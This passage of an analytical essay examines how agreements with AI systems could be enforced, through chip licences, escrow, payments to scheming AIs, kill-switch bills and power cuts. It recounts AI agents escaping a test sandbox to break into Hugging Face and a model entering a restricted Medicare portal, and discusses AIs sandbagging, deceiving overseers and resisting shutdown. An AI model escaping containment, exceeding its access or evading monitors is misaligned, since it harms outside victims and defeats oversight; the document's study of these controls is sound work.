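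Critics, including analysts at RAND and MIRI, have questioned whether this would work. A rival would have to recognise a bid for dominance in time, and much of the evidence could be inside a company's computers or hard to tell from ordinary research. Sabotage might delay a project without ending it, especially if the developers had copied the model elsewhere. The threat could also encourage states to hide their data centres or harden them against attack. And rivals would hesitate to bomb the data centres of a nuclear power that might retaliate with force.

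MAIM is far from automatic. It has no agreed trigger, and spies would have to find the breach, analysts interpret it, leaders choose a reply and saboteurs carry it out. It lacks even the default that made snapback partly automatic. A state could automate MAIM by letting a computer attack any project that seemed too advanced, but this would recreate the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, and the two sides would probably interpret "too advanced" differently.

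Some details of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal would still be useful in an agreement with an AI. They want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would harm fewer people. A developer could apply the second idea by keeping hospital systems out of the data centre that runs the AI's own projects. It could then cut off those projects as a warning without disrupting hospitals.

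## Which automatic remedies could an agreement with an AI contain?

Automatic remedies could take away computing power, money or legal rights after a breach, and could compensate the AI if humans break the agreement. Engineers have developed the computing-power remedies in the most detail. Most of their designs are for governments that distrust each other's AI projects, so applying them to an agreement with an AI is again an analogy.

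### Chips that enforce a rule

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that passes in or out. It attaches a signed receipt to the chip's results, showing how much computation went into them. The receipts can be added up to give the total for a whole training run, which outsiders can check without seeing the model.

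The guarantee processor can also enforce rules. If an agreement limits how much computing a model may use in training, the processor blocks any operation that would exceed the limit. Like the Airlock, this prevents a breach, whereas a remedy responds after one has happened. Petrie and colleagues consider prevention potentially more secure because it doesn't depend on finding violators and deterring them with punishment. A rule in the hardware could therefore restrain even an AI that doesn't mind losing anything.

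Chips can detect a breach only from the computation they run. They can't distinguish a user who searches a computer system for weaknesses to repair from one who plans to exploit them. Chips could hold an AI to a limit on computing, but probably not to a promise to be honest with its developer. People or other monitors would have to detect a breach of that kind of promise, and the chips could only carry out the response.

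The enclosure also responds automatically to a break-in. If its sensors detect one, they wipe the secret keys inside, and they could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. The designers keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Like Kahn's machine, it cannot be called off, but a mistake would destroy only one chip.

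### Permissions that expire

Petrie and colleagues propose that a chip should work only while it has a valid licence, a signed permission with an expiry date. The authority stops the chip by not issuing the next licence. They propose this instead of sending the chip a message to stop, which they point out is unreliable because the chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block the message. An AI that had taken over a data centre's network could also block messages, but this would not keep a licensed chip running, since it would block the renewal too.

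The yearly certificate under the Pressler Amendment worked in much the same way, but a chip would carry out the consequence itself.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that lock if their rules are not updated before they expire, after three months in the paper's example. The rules bind every chip, and a chip accepts new ones only if every required approver has signed them. The approvers would probably be major states. In an agreement with an AI, they might be the developer, a regulator and the data centre's operator.

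If chips stop working when their rules expire, and every approver must sign each update, one approver can shut down all the chips by withholding its signature. Under snapback, by contrast, France had to act by sending a letter. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of the approvers, or even a single one, extend the rules already in force. However, an approver could then agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own chips. Chips could prove which version they are running, but a government might claim that the chips it was hiding had been lost in transit.

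Another safeguard is a baseline, a short list of permitted computations that a chip falls back on when its licence or rules expire. The baseline could allow any work on a very small cluster of chips, or specific programs that the authorities have approved. It could keep the hospitals' systems running while the AI's own projects stopped. Petrie and colleagues warn that a baseline is hard to get right, because the people who wrote it could not reliably force anyone to install a corrected version. An AI might find a loophole that stayed open for the life of the chip.

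Withholding a licence takes effect only when the current one runs out. If licences last three months and the authority detects a breach on a random day, the chip keeps working for about 45 days on average. To stop an AI with a breakout time of six hours, licences would have to last well under six hours, and something could go wrong at each renewal.

A licence can also limit how much work a chip does. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how people could share control of AI agents, has people decide on a licence through a slow process and the chip enforce it through a fast one. The chip deducts its work from a computing budget in the licence, without a network connection, and halts when the budget is used up or the licence expires. Suppose an AI receives a licence each morning for its daily limit of 1,000 units. If it works 50% faster than it should, it uses them up after 16 hours. It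 cannot exceed the daily limit on those chips, even if nobody monitors its use.

### What developers could use now

Nobody has yet built most of this hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI computing by how close they are to use, and puts off-switches inside chips among those that are plausible but lack working prototypes. In the most detailed design, thousands of small security blocks each control an essential piece of the chip's logic and stop it when the licence runs out. Ten thousand blocks would occupy less than 1% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A milder scheme from RAND would reduce a chip with an expired licence to 1% of its normal performance.

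Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) set a goal of having it ready by 2027, in time for major new data centres. That now looks optimistic. Even the simpler requirements, such as an accurate clock for checking whether the chip's licence has expired, take work.

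Legislators have so far concentrated on finding chips, which helps detect a breach but isn't enough to respond to one. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for checking whether someone has illegally diverted them, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The chip industry's association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that tracking is feasible.

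*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international treaties. Four include off-switches, three include licences that work without a network connection, and four require an authority to approve training runs in advance. If monitoring leaves doubts, the paper's last resort is to cut the power to the whole building, which needs no special chips. This is reliable only for the chips inside, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner.

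A developer that wanted an automatic remedy now would probably use a cloud service's ordinary controls. Cloud providers already suspend accounts and restrict how many chips a customer can use. A program could do either when a meter reading exceeds the limit, which would be enough for a protective suspension. This approach would be less secure than special hardware, particularly if the AI helped maintain the software.

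### Should the chips verify or enforce?

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement between states. Under a verification agreement, chips produce proof of what they have been used for, and governments respond if the proof is missing or reveals a breach. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work themselves. They conclude that verification agreements would usually be more stable.

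Their model has two rival blocs, which can keep an agreement to limit their AI development or secretly break it. Once one bloc detects the other's breach, both race for dominance. The race may end in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise one bloc wins and the other again gets nothing. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the chance of disaster, and *F* the chance that the bloc that cheats first would win if there is no disaster. Neither bloc gains by cheating as long as

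*W*(1 − *D*)*F* < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the status quo and that the chance of disaster is at least 10%. The agreement is then stable if the first to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. (Their main text rounds this to 75% and describes winning as worth at least 1.5 times the status quo, but a more valuable prize makes cheating more tempting, so 1.5 has to be a maximum.) The result depends heavily on these assumptions:

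| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of disaster (*D*) | Agreement is stable if *F* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% |

Verification keeps *F* near 50%, because the injured bloc can switch its own chips to unrestricted work as soon as it detects a breach. Under a ruleset, a bloc that had secretly found a way around the rules would be free of them while its rival's chips remained restricted. It could also refuse to sign the update that would release its rival's chips. A software flaw might let it free many of its own chips at once. This possibility could deter governments from signing a ruleset agreement.

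Verification has a drawback too. Both blocs keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapses, each can immediately use all of its chips for forbidden work. The resulting race could be faster and more dangerous than one without any agreement. In the model, this danger also discourages cheating, because it raises *D*.

Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where breaking the rules for a few hours could bring catastrophe or lasting dominance. Even an immediate response might then come too late, so it's better for the chips to prevent the breach. Writing in April 2025 about rival states, they did not find such a case particularly plausible.

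It is easier to imagine with an AI as the other party, because an AI that only had to copy itself to computers elsewhere might need hours or less. The first reason for preferring verification is also weaker, because the rules would bind the chips that run the AI and leave the developer free to cut the power. The two sides also may not fear the same disaster, since the AI might regard escaping human control as winning, while humans would regard it as a catastrophe.

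The last row of the table illustrates this. In the earlier example, a successful breach was worth 100 to the AI and compliance 20, so *W* is 5. An AI that fears no disaster then complies only if its chance of a successful breach is below 20%. A developer should therefore prefer to prevent breaches that would be quick and irreversible, such as copying the AI out of the data centre. Verification followed by a suspension may be enough for slower breaches, such as using somewhat too much computing.

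### Deposits and payments in stages

Money held by a third party is easier to take back than a stolen copy of an AI. In escrow, a third party keeps an asset and returns it only on agreed terms. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could use escrow to convince other countries that it will hold back on AI development. The United States would hand over money, other assets or perhaps computing power, and get them back only if it kept its word.

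The proposal has three weaknesses. The parties must decide when to return the deposit, and a fixed repayment schedule may do little to prove that the country will keep its word afterwards. The deposit a government could politically afford may be small compared with what powerful AI is worth. A country with powerful AI might also steal the deposit back, though the holder might be able to destroy it first.

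An AI that broke an agreement could do the same, so a deposit is most useful while the AI is still fairly weak. The AI also needs something to deposit. Suppose it earns 20 in each round of cooperation and leaves half in escrow. In the example with a slow response, humans had to threaten a loss of about 69 to deter a breach. The AI's deposit would not reach that amount until the seventh round. Until then, humans would have to limit what the AI could gain or provide the deposit themselves.

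Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* takes the second approach. It concerns AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. A developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would stop sabotaging safety research, reveal security flaws it knows about, or show how it could deceive its overseers. Once the developer confirmed part of the work, the AI could spend part of the money on anything harmless. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept the agreement.

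If an AI is paid only after someone confirms its work, humans can punish a breach by doing nothing, but they can also cheat the AI that way. The agreement could instead release each payment on a set date unless an independent arbiter found a breach. The trustees could still refuse any harmful use of the money. Paying an AI by mistake would then waste some money, while leaving its computing power on by mistake could do much more harm. It therefore seems reasonable that, by default, payments should go ahead and computing licences should lapse.

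Stopping future payments is a weaker deterrent when fewer payments remain. If an AI is due five payments of 20, a breach after the second costs it 60 and a breach after the last costs it nothing. Keeping most of the money until the end solves this for the humans, but it requires the AI to trust people for years, perhaps long after its developer has replaced it with a newer model.

A computer program, rather than trustees, could hold the money. Smart contracts are programs, usually on a blockchain, that transfer an asset when they receive a particular signal. For example, a program might hold an AI's deposit and send it to a charity after ten minutes of signed meter readings above the limit. The developer shouldn't receive the money, because it would then profit from a broken meter. The transfer could take seconds, but the program would rely entirely on the meter's readings, and its mistakes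 couldn't be corrected if nobody could stop the program.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that, before signing a contract, the parties list every assumption it still depends on, the evidence for each, who is responsible for it, and how they will respond if it fails. Here, they would list the assumption that the meter works and say who pays if it does not. A deposit or insurance policy helps only if it covers what went wrong, the parties can prove the claim, and the money is available.

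### Which losses would an AI mind?

Redwood Research lists some goals an AI might have that people could satisfy fairly cheaply. The AI might care about its own well-being or about a cause such as animal welfare, or it might want matter arranged in an odd way without caring much about the amount. The foundation could donate to the AI's chosen cause, buy it computing time to think about its values, or pay to run copies of it later. An AI that expected one of these things would have something to lose.

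The share of resources an AI would accept in a deal depends on how much it values having more. Suppose it has a 30% chance of seizing everything and would get nothing if it failed. If doubling its share always doubles the value to the AI, it will accept only a deal that gives it more than 30%. But if the value grows with the square root of the share, anything above 9% is enough, because the square root of 0.09 is 0.3. For an AI with a 1% chance, the thresholds are 1% and 0.01%. Humans could therefore give a weak, easily satisfied AI a very small share, and it could still have a lot to lose by breaking the deal.

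For forfeiture to work, the expected loss must also exceed what the AI gives up by complying. Mohseni considers a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a share *x* of their resources, and misaligned variants leave nothing. If monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources, misaligned variants spread whenever *σq* is less than *x*. If aligned variants leave humans 30% and monitors detect half of the misaligned ones, monitors must take at least 60% of a detected variant's resources to prevent this spread. If they detect only a quarter, even taking everything would not be enough.

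Automatic forfeiture is less reliable if the monitors are AIs from the same population as the AIs they watch, because misaligned monitors will not report other misaligned AIs. Suppose monitors take everything from the misaligned AIs they catch, and would catch 60% of them if all the monitors were aligned. Misaligned AIs then die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more than half. An automatic forfeiture should therefore depend on monitors that don't share the AI's goals, preferably a simple meter.

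An agreement could use the loss of legal rights as a remedy only if the AI had legal rights. Salib and Goldstein argue that the private rights they propose for AIs would have to come before most legal duties. An AI that owned money could pay damages, and one that traded regularly could lose its customers. Corporations already have these rights, although they too are non-human and may have goals that others dislike.

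### When humans break their word

Most of the remedies so far protect humans from the AI, but the AI is at risk too. Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law, a company would have strong reason to replace an AI whose goals overlap 40% with its own with one whose goals overlap 80%. If the company had promised not to replace the AI, the AI would have nobody to complain to.

Humans would also gain from being bound by an agreement. Mohseni finds that both sides lose when humans halt an AI's work, and that a credible promise could avoid this loss. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI does better by seeming less capable, which makes tests of its capabilities less informative.

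Negotiating is risky for the AI. It might admit to sabotage in the hope of a deal, and its developer might then retrain it without compensating it. By default, the AI would not remember the conversation, though the developer would. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to promise to compensate an AI that reveals it is misaligned.

The agreement could make several remedies automatic. The developer could deposit the AI's reward with a third party at the start, who would release the money if the developer failed to confirm the AI's work by a deadline. The developer could also post a bond, which would go to the AI's foundation if the developer withdrew the promised computing power without a recorded breach. The AI could stop its paid work until the developer paid what it owed. But the limits on the AI's computing should stay in force, because they protect people outside the dispute.

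The contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would let an AI sue for what it was owed, and the property rights would let it keep the award. The AI would need both, since a right to payment is worthless if the company can take the payment back. This remedy would not be automatic, because the AI would still have to go to court. A deposit could cover the developer's obligations during the case.

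*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, an online essay from June 2025, says that AIs probably won't gain such rights soon enough. It suggests that the company make contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. Each of them would publicly recommend that AIs work for the company, and the company would owe them payment if the AI kept its side of the agreement. They would promise to spend the money as the AI asked. If the company didn't pay, they could sue it and spend the award in the same way.

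With this arrangement, the AI has to trust a court to enforce an ordinary contract between a person and a company, and trust the person to keep a promise that no court could enforce. The AI could reduce the risk by choosing people in several countries. The essay's author came to think that the credibility would come mostly from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and less from the legal device.

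### Who controls the courts and the hardware?

The obvious objection is that humans run the courts, own the chips and decide what the AI sees. A reader of the essay argued that an AI would have good reason to doubt that human courts would be fair in a dispute between it and humans. Another pointed out that the AI might be unable to tell whether the company had really signed anything, since the company could fake the evidence.

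The essay's scheme partly answers the worry about the courts, because the claimant is a person with familiar rights. It helps little if the court takes years and the AI needs the remedy within weeks, which is another reason to hand over the money beforehand. The essay offers no clever solution to faked evidence, but suggests that an AI that moves freely around the internet is easier to convince, because a company could hardly fake everything it saw. A video call from a trusted person is also harder to forge than an email. However, an AI with free access to the internet is harder to monitor, and a tightly controlled AI, which may be the safest to use, has the least reason to believe its developer.

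Training AIs on false facts, as developers sometimes do in tests, could make it even harder for AIs to trust promises. A Redwood Research essay suggests building a record of kept promises, starting with deals that pay at once for an improvement the AI can demonstrate immediately. To help build that record, its author would be happy to donate $100 to a malaria charity at an AI's request. Much larger payments would have to wait until people could spot and stop a dangerous AI.

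Sharing out the keys is a partial answer to human control of the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip could run on a licence from any one of several states, so that all of them would have to refuse before it stopped. By analogy, an AI's computing licence could come from the developer, a regulator or a trustee chosen by the AI. Suppose each of them would wrongly refuse a compliant AI 10% of the time and would correctly refuse one in breach 90% of the time, independently of the others:

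| Refusals needed to stop the AI | Chance of stopping a compliant AI | Chance of stopping an AI in breach |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 3% | 97% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 73% |

Requiring two of the three trustees to refuse protects the AI from most mistakes or bad faith and still stops nearly every breach. Both protections would be less reliable if the trustees faced the same political pressure or read the same faulty meter. The response to a breach would also be weaker if the AI had bribed or persuaded a trustee.

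Critics of the essay's scheme worry about that kind of influence. One reader feared that prominent researchers would come to feel obliged to an AI, which would give the AI a new way to manipulate society, and that individual researchers might start negotiating with AIs on their own. Another worried that the payments would go to the models that were best at arguing that people owed them something. A more sympathetic reader argued that a credible deal makes an AI less likely to try something drastic when it has few other options, because it has something to claim. Both sides have a point, so it would be sensible to make the trustees' dealings with the AI visible to outsiders and to prevent any one trustee from controlling the computing power.

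No arrangement of keys prevents humans from unplugging the machines, and most people would want to keep that power over an AI whose goals they cannot check. An agreement can penalize humans for using that power in bad faith and pay the AI if they do, but payment may not be much of a remedy for an AI that wants above all to keep running.

### The remedies compared

The speeds below are rough estimates for the step from trigger to effect, and leave out the time needed to detect the breach.

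| Remedy | What triggers it | Who or what carries it out | How fast | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on a forbidden computation (prevention) | The computation itself | Guarantee processor | Immediately | Yes, with new signed rules |
| Cut in cloud access | Meter reading above the limit | Provider's software | Seconds to minutes | Yes |
| Expiry of a licence | No renewal by the deadline | Chip | When the current licence ends | Yes, with a new licence |
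| Power cut to a data centre | Breach or serious doubt | Operator | Minutes after the decision | Mostly, but some work may be lost |
| Destruction of a chip | Break-in at the enclosure | Tamper sensors and fuses | Immediately | No |
| Loss of a deposit | Meter signal or arbiter's finding | Program or third party | Seconds for a program, longer for an arbiter | Only if the recipient returns it |
| Withholding of a staged payment | Arbiter's finding of a breach | Trustees | On the next payment date | Yes, by paying late |
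| Payment of the developer's bond to the AI's foundation | Promised computing power withdrawn without a recorded breach | Third party | Days, or years if it goes to court | Not easily once the money is spent |
| Pause in the AI's paid work | Payment missed by the developer | The AI | Immediately | Yes |

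## Would automation make the response fast enough?

A cloud provider's software can cut an AI's computing power within minutes of a trigger, but something has to set off that trigger. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took 11 days to notice one break-in by its own AI agents, and the Australian government didn't hear about another for almost three months. These cases are only analogous to a breach of an agreement, because the agents had no agreement with OpenAI. But the agents acted without permission both times, and the delays give a rough idea of how long people take to respond.

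### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Agents running on two of the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they hoped to find solutions to the tasks. OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
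|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and copy data and source code |
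| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI has shut down nearly all work with the main model's family |

The breakout time was about five days, from when the agents got back onto the internet to when they had copied Hugging Face's source code. OpenAI took eleven and a half days to detect the breach, about one more to attribute it, and another three to complete most of the shutdown. The alert on 19 July came more than six days after the agents had copied the source code, so even an instant response to it would have been too late to protect Hugging Face.

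Attribution was difficult because each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but the company did not know whose agents they were. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when its investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its own agents had stored. By then Hugging Face had ended the attack without OpenAI's help, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

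The alert on 27 June is a better argument for automation. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board. Detection and attribution had both worked, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. A rule that suspended any test in which agents used an unapproved channel would have stopped this one two weeks before the break-in.

However, the suspension would have had to last until OpenAI understood the problem. The responders acted quickly on 5 July, taking the service offline that day and blocking the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed two days later, and within about a day the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although another team had noticed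 it in May. An agreement with an AI should therefore state both what triggers a protective suspension and what the developer must establish before lifting it.

### A 30-minute deadline

After the break-in, OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Automated monitors read the agents' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI now wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

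Like the snapback, this changes the default, so an unresolved doubt now leads to a pause. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03. By 14:43 the agents were reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems, and by 16:48 they had created a new administrator account. The same 30-minute deadline would have required OpenAI's staff to pause the tests by 12:33.

People still have to order the pause, but OpenAI is working on a way to end tests if nobody answers an alert. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

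OpenAI also believes that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, staff who took an hour to respond would easily have been fast enough, and nearly all of the improvement would have come from earlier detection. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so a new kind of breach may take longer to notice.

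Another developer's tests suggest that some breaches would go unnoticed. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time but never detected 20 others, so no automatic response would help with those 20, however fast it was.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives both dates and attributes the first to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese.

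The model had opened "public and non-public files", according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to discover the breach and the time it took to tell anyone outside the company. An automatic rule could remove most of the second delay. For example, an agreement could require the monitor to alert a regulator and any known victim when it alerts the developer. The recipients would still have to act on the alert. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays in Canberra.

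### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The bill would give the government power to order a shutdown and require large AI companies to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems.

The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Such incidents include an AI hiding its actions from a monitor or interfering with a shutdown, so the government would not have to wait until people had died. The secretary of homeland security would consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and determine whether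 an incident had occurred. If so, the secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, up to shutting the system down.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. If it ignored the order, it would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day.

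The bill therefore makes a shutdown order hard to delay once it is issued, but doesn't require the secretary to issue one. Consultation has no deadline, and the secretary may choose not to act even after finding that an incident has occurred. The same weakness kept the snapback unused for six years while each government put off sending a letter.

The 15-day reporting deadline is also long compared with the Hugging Face break-in. If a company reported on the last permitted day, the officials took two days to decide, and the company took one day to comply, the shutdown would come 18 days after the company noticed the incident. The agents took only five days to reach Hugging Face's source code. The secretary could act sooner on information from elsewhere, such as a victim's announcement, but would first have to find out whose AI was responsible.

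The bill may not have covered the break-in. Its definition excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", probably so that companies could safely provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory. The OpenAI agents were taking a test, but they had left the controlled environment where it was supposed to happen. Officials and company lawyers could have spent days arguing over which of these facts mattered. An agreement with an AI should settle this beforehand, for instance by treating any contact with an outside system as a possible breach, whatever the AI was doing at the time.

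In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. Automating a response would force them to answer these questions, because no one would interpret a vague rule before the system acted, but it would also make a bad answer more dangerous.

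In August Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). The official record lists it as introduced in the House, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* mentions a related proposal that would shorten the reporting deadline to seven days and give the department 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents. Both deadlines are for sharing information and would not stop an AI.

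### A treaty with two main judges

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind FairBot, has drafted an agreement between states that would also leave the response to people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training any AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring.

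These limits would make good triggers, because a meter can count operations. But governments would have to decide on each of the enforcement measures that Scher and colleagues describe: sanctions, visa bans, export controls and, if needed, the disruption of a forbidden project. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can change the rules quickly. If both members had to agree, though, either could block measures against itself or an ally, as the permanent members of the Security Council can.

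How long the council has to deliberate depends partly on the violator's hardware. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do in training, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, and a cluster of 100,000 would reach it in seven hours. Two governments could perhaps agree on sanctions in 29 days, but not in seven hours.

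Crossing the limit would not immediately produce a superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much computing to train as the limit allows. The real breakout time would therefore be longer than these figures, perhaps by months. A council is more useful against a slow project by a rival state than against an AI that is already running. For faster projects, the draft relies on locating chips and monitoring their use, so that inspectors can catch forbidden training before it finishes.

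### Who could pull the plug?

Even after the right people have decided to stop an AI, they may not be able to do it quickly. In October 2026 researchers at Brown University and elsewhere published a study of what would happen if the US government wanted to cut the power to an AI that had escaped its developer's control. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". They put the power cut at the end of a ladder of six measures:

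| Measure | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary disconnection from networks and accounts | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are already running elsewhere |
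| 4. Shutdown of the data centre | Operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Forced disconnection from the internet | Network companies | The authorities must reach many companies, and their legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

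Electricity law has no procedure for urgently disconnecting a customer because of what its computers are doing to people far away. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that officials could ask a court for an order, but the AI might have copied itself elsewhere by the time they got one. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

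Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why the earlier measures might fail and leave only the power cut. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, the AI may have turned the developer's own systems against it, or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control. Deciding the response in advance would help most when the developer is unwilling or agreement is slow. A developer could sign a contract that allowed its cloud provider and data centre operator to cut off the AI as soon as a trigger occurred. Nobody would need a court order to overcome the developer's objections, because it would already have consented.

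A faster decision does not solve the other two problems, which are failures of execution. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to stop it. The parties to an agreement could avoid this mistake by rehearsing the response. If a practice shutdown takes six hours because nobody has the key to the backup generators, the parties should use six hours in their calculations until they find a faster way.

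The study deals only with AIs that could not quickly move to other computers. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an AI that can move before people detect it and issue an order. The response would then take longer than the breakout time, even if the law were perfect.

### Which delays can automation remove?

Suppose that people need 30 days to detect a breach, 10 to attribute it, 60 to decide what to do and 5 to carry out the decision. These numbers are invented, though 60 days would be quick by the standards of Krasnoyarsk or the snapback. The table compares the total of 105 days with several faster arrangements and two breakout times:

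| Arrangement | Detection | Attribution | Decision | Execution | Total | With a 90-day breakout | With a 7-day breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide | 30 | 10 | 60 | 5 | 105 | 15 days late | 98 days late |
| Response goes ahead after 30 days unless people stop it | 30 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 75 | 15 days early | 68 days late |
| Automatic decision | 30 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 45 days early | 38 days late |
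| Immediate suspension by software, before attribution | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 days early | 23 days late |
| The same, with detection in one day | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 89 days early | 6 days early |

Automating the decision cuts the total response time from 105 days to 45. With a breakout time of 90 days, the response would arrive 45 days early instead of 15 days late. Full automation is more than the humans need, since they would be in time if they decided in under 45 days. They could give themselves 30 days to check the facts and let the response go ahead if they had not stopped it by then. A default with a deadline keeps most of the benefit of careful thought, provided that the deadline leaves enough time for the response to arrive before breakout.

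With a breakout time of seven days, the automatic decision is still 38 days late. If the humans also suspended the AI before attributing the breach, and used software that took effect at once, they would still be 23 days late because detection alone takes 30. Cutting detection to one day as well would make the response fast enough. Without the other changes, even instant detection would not be enough, because attribution and execution would still take 15 days.

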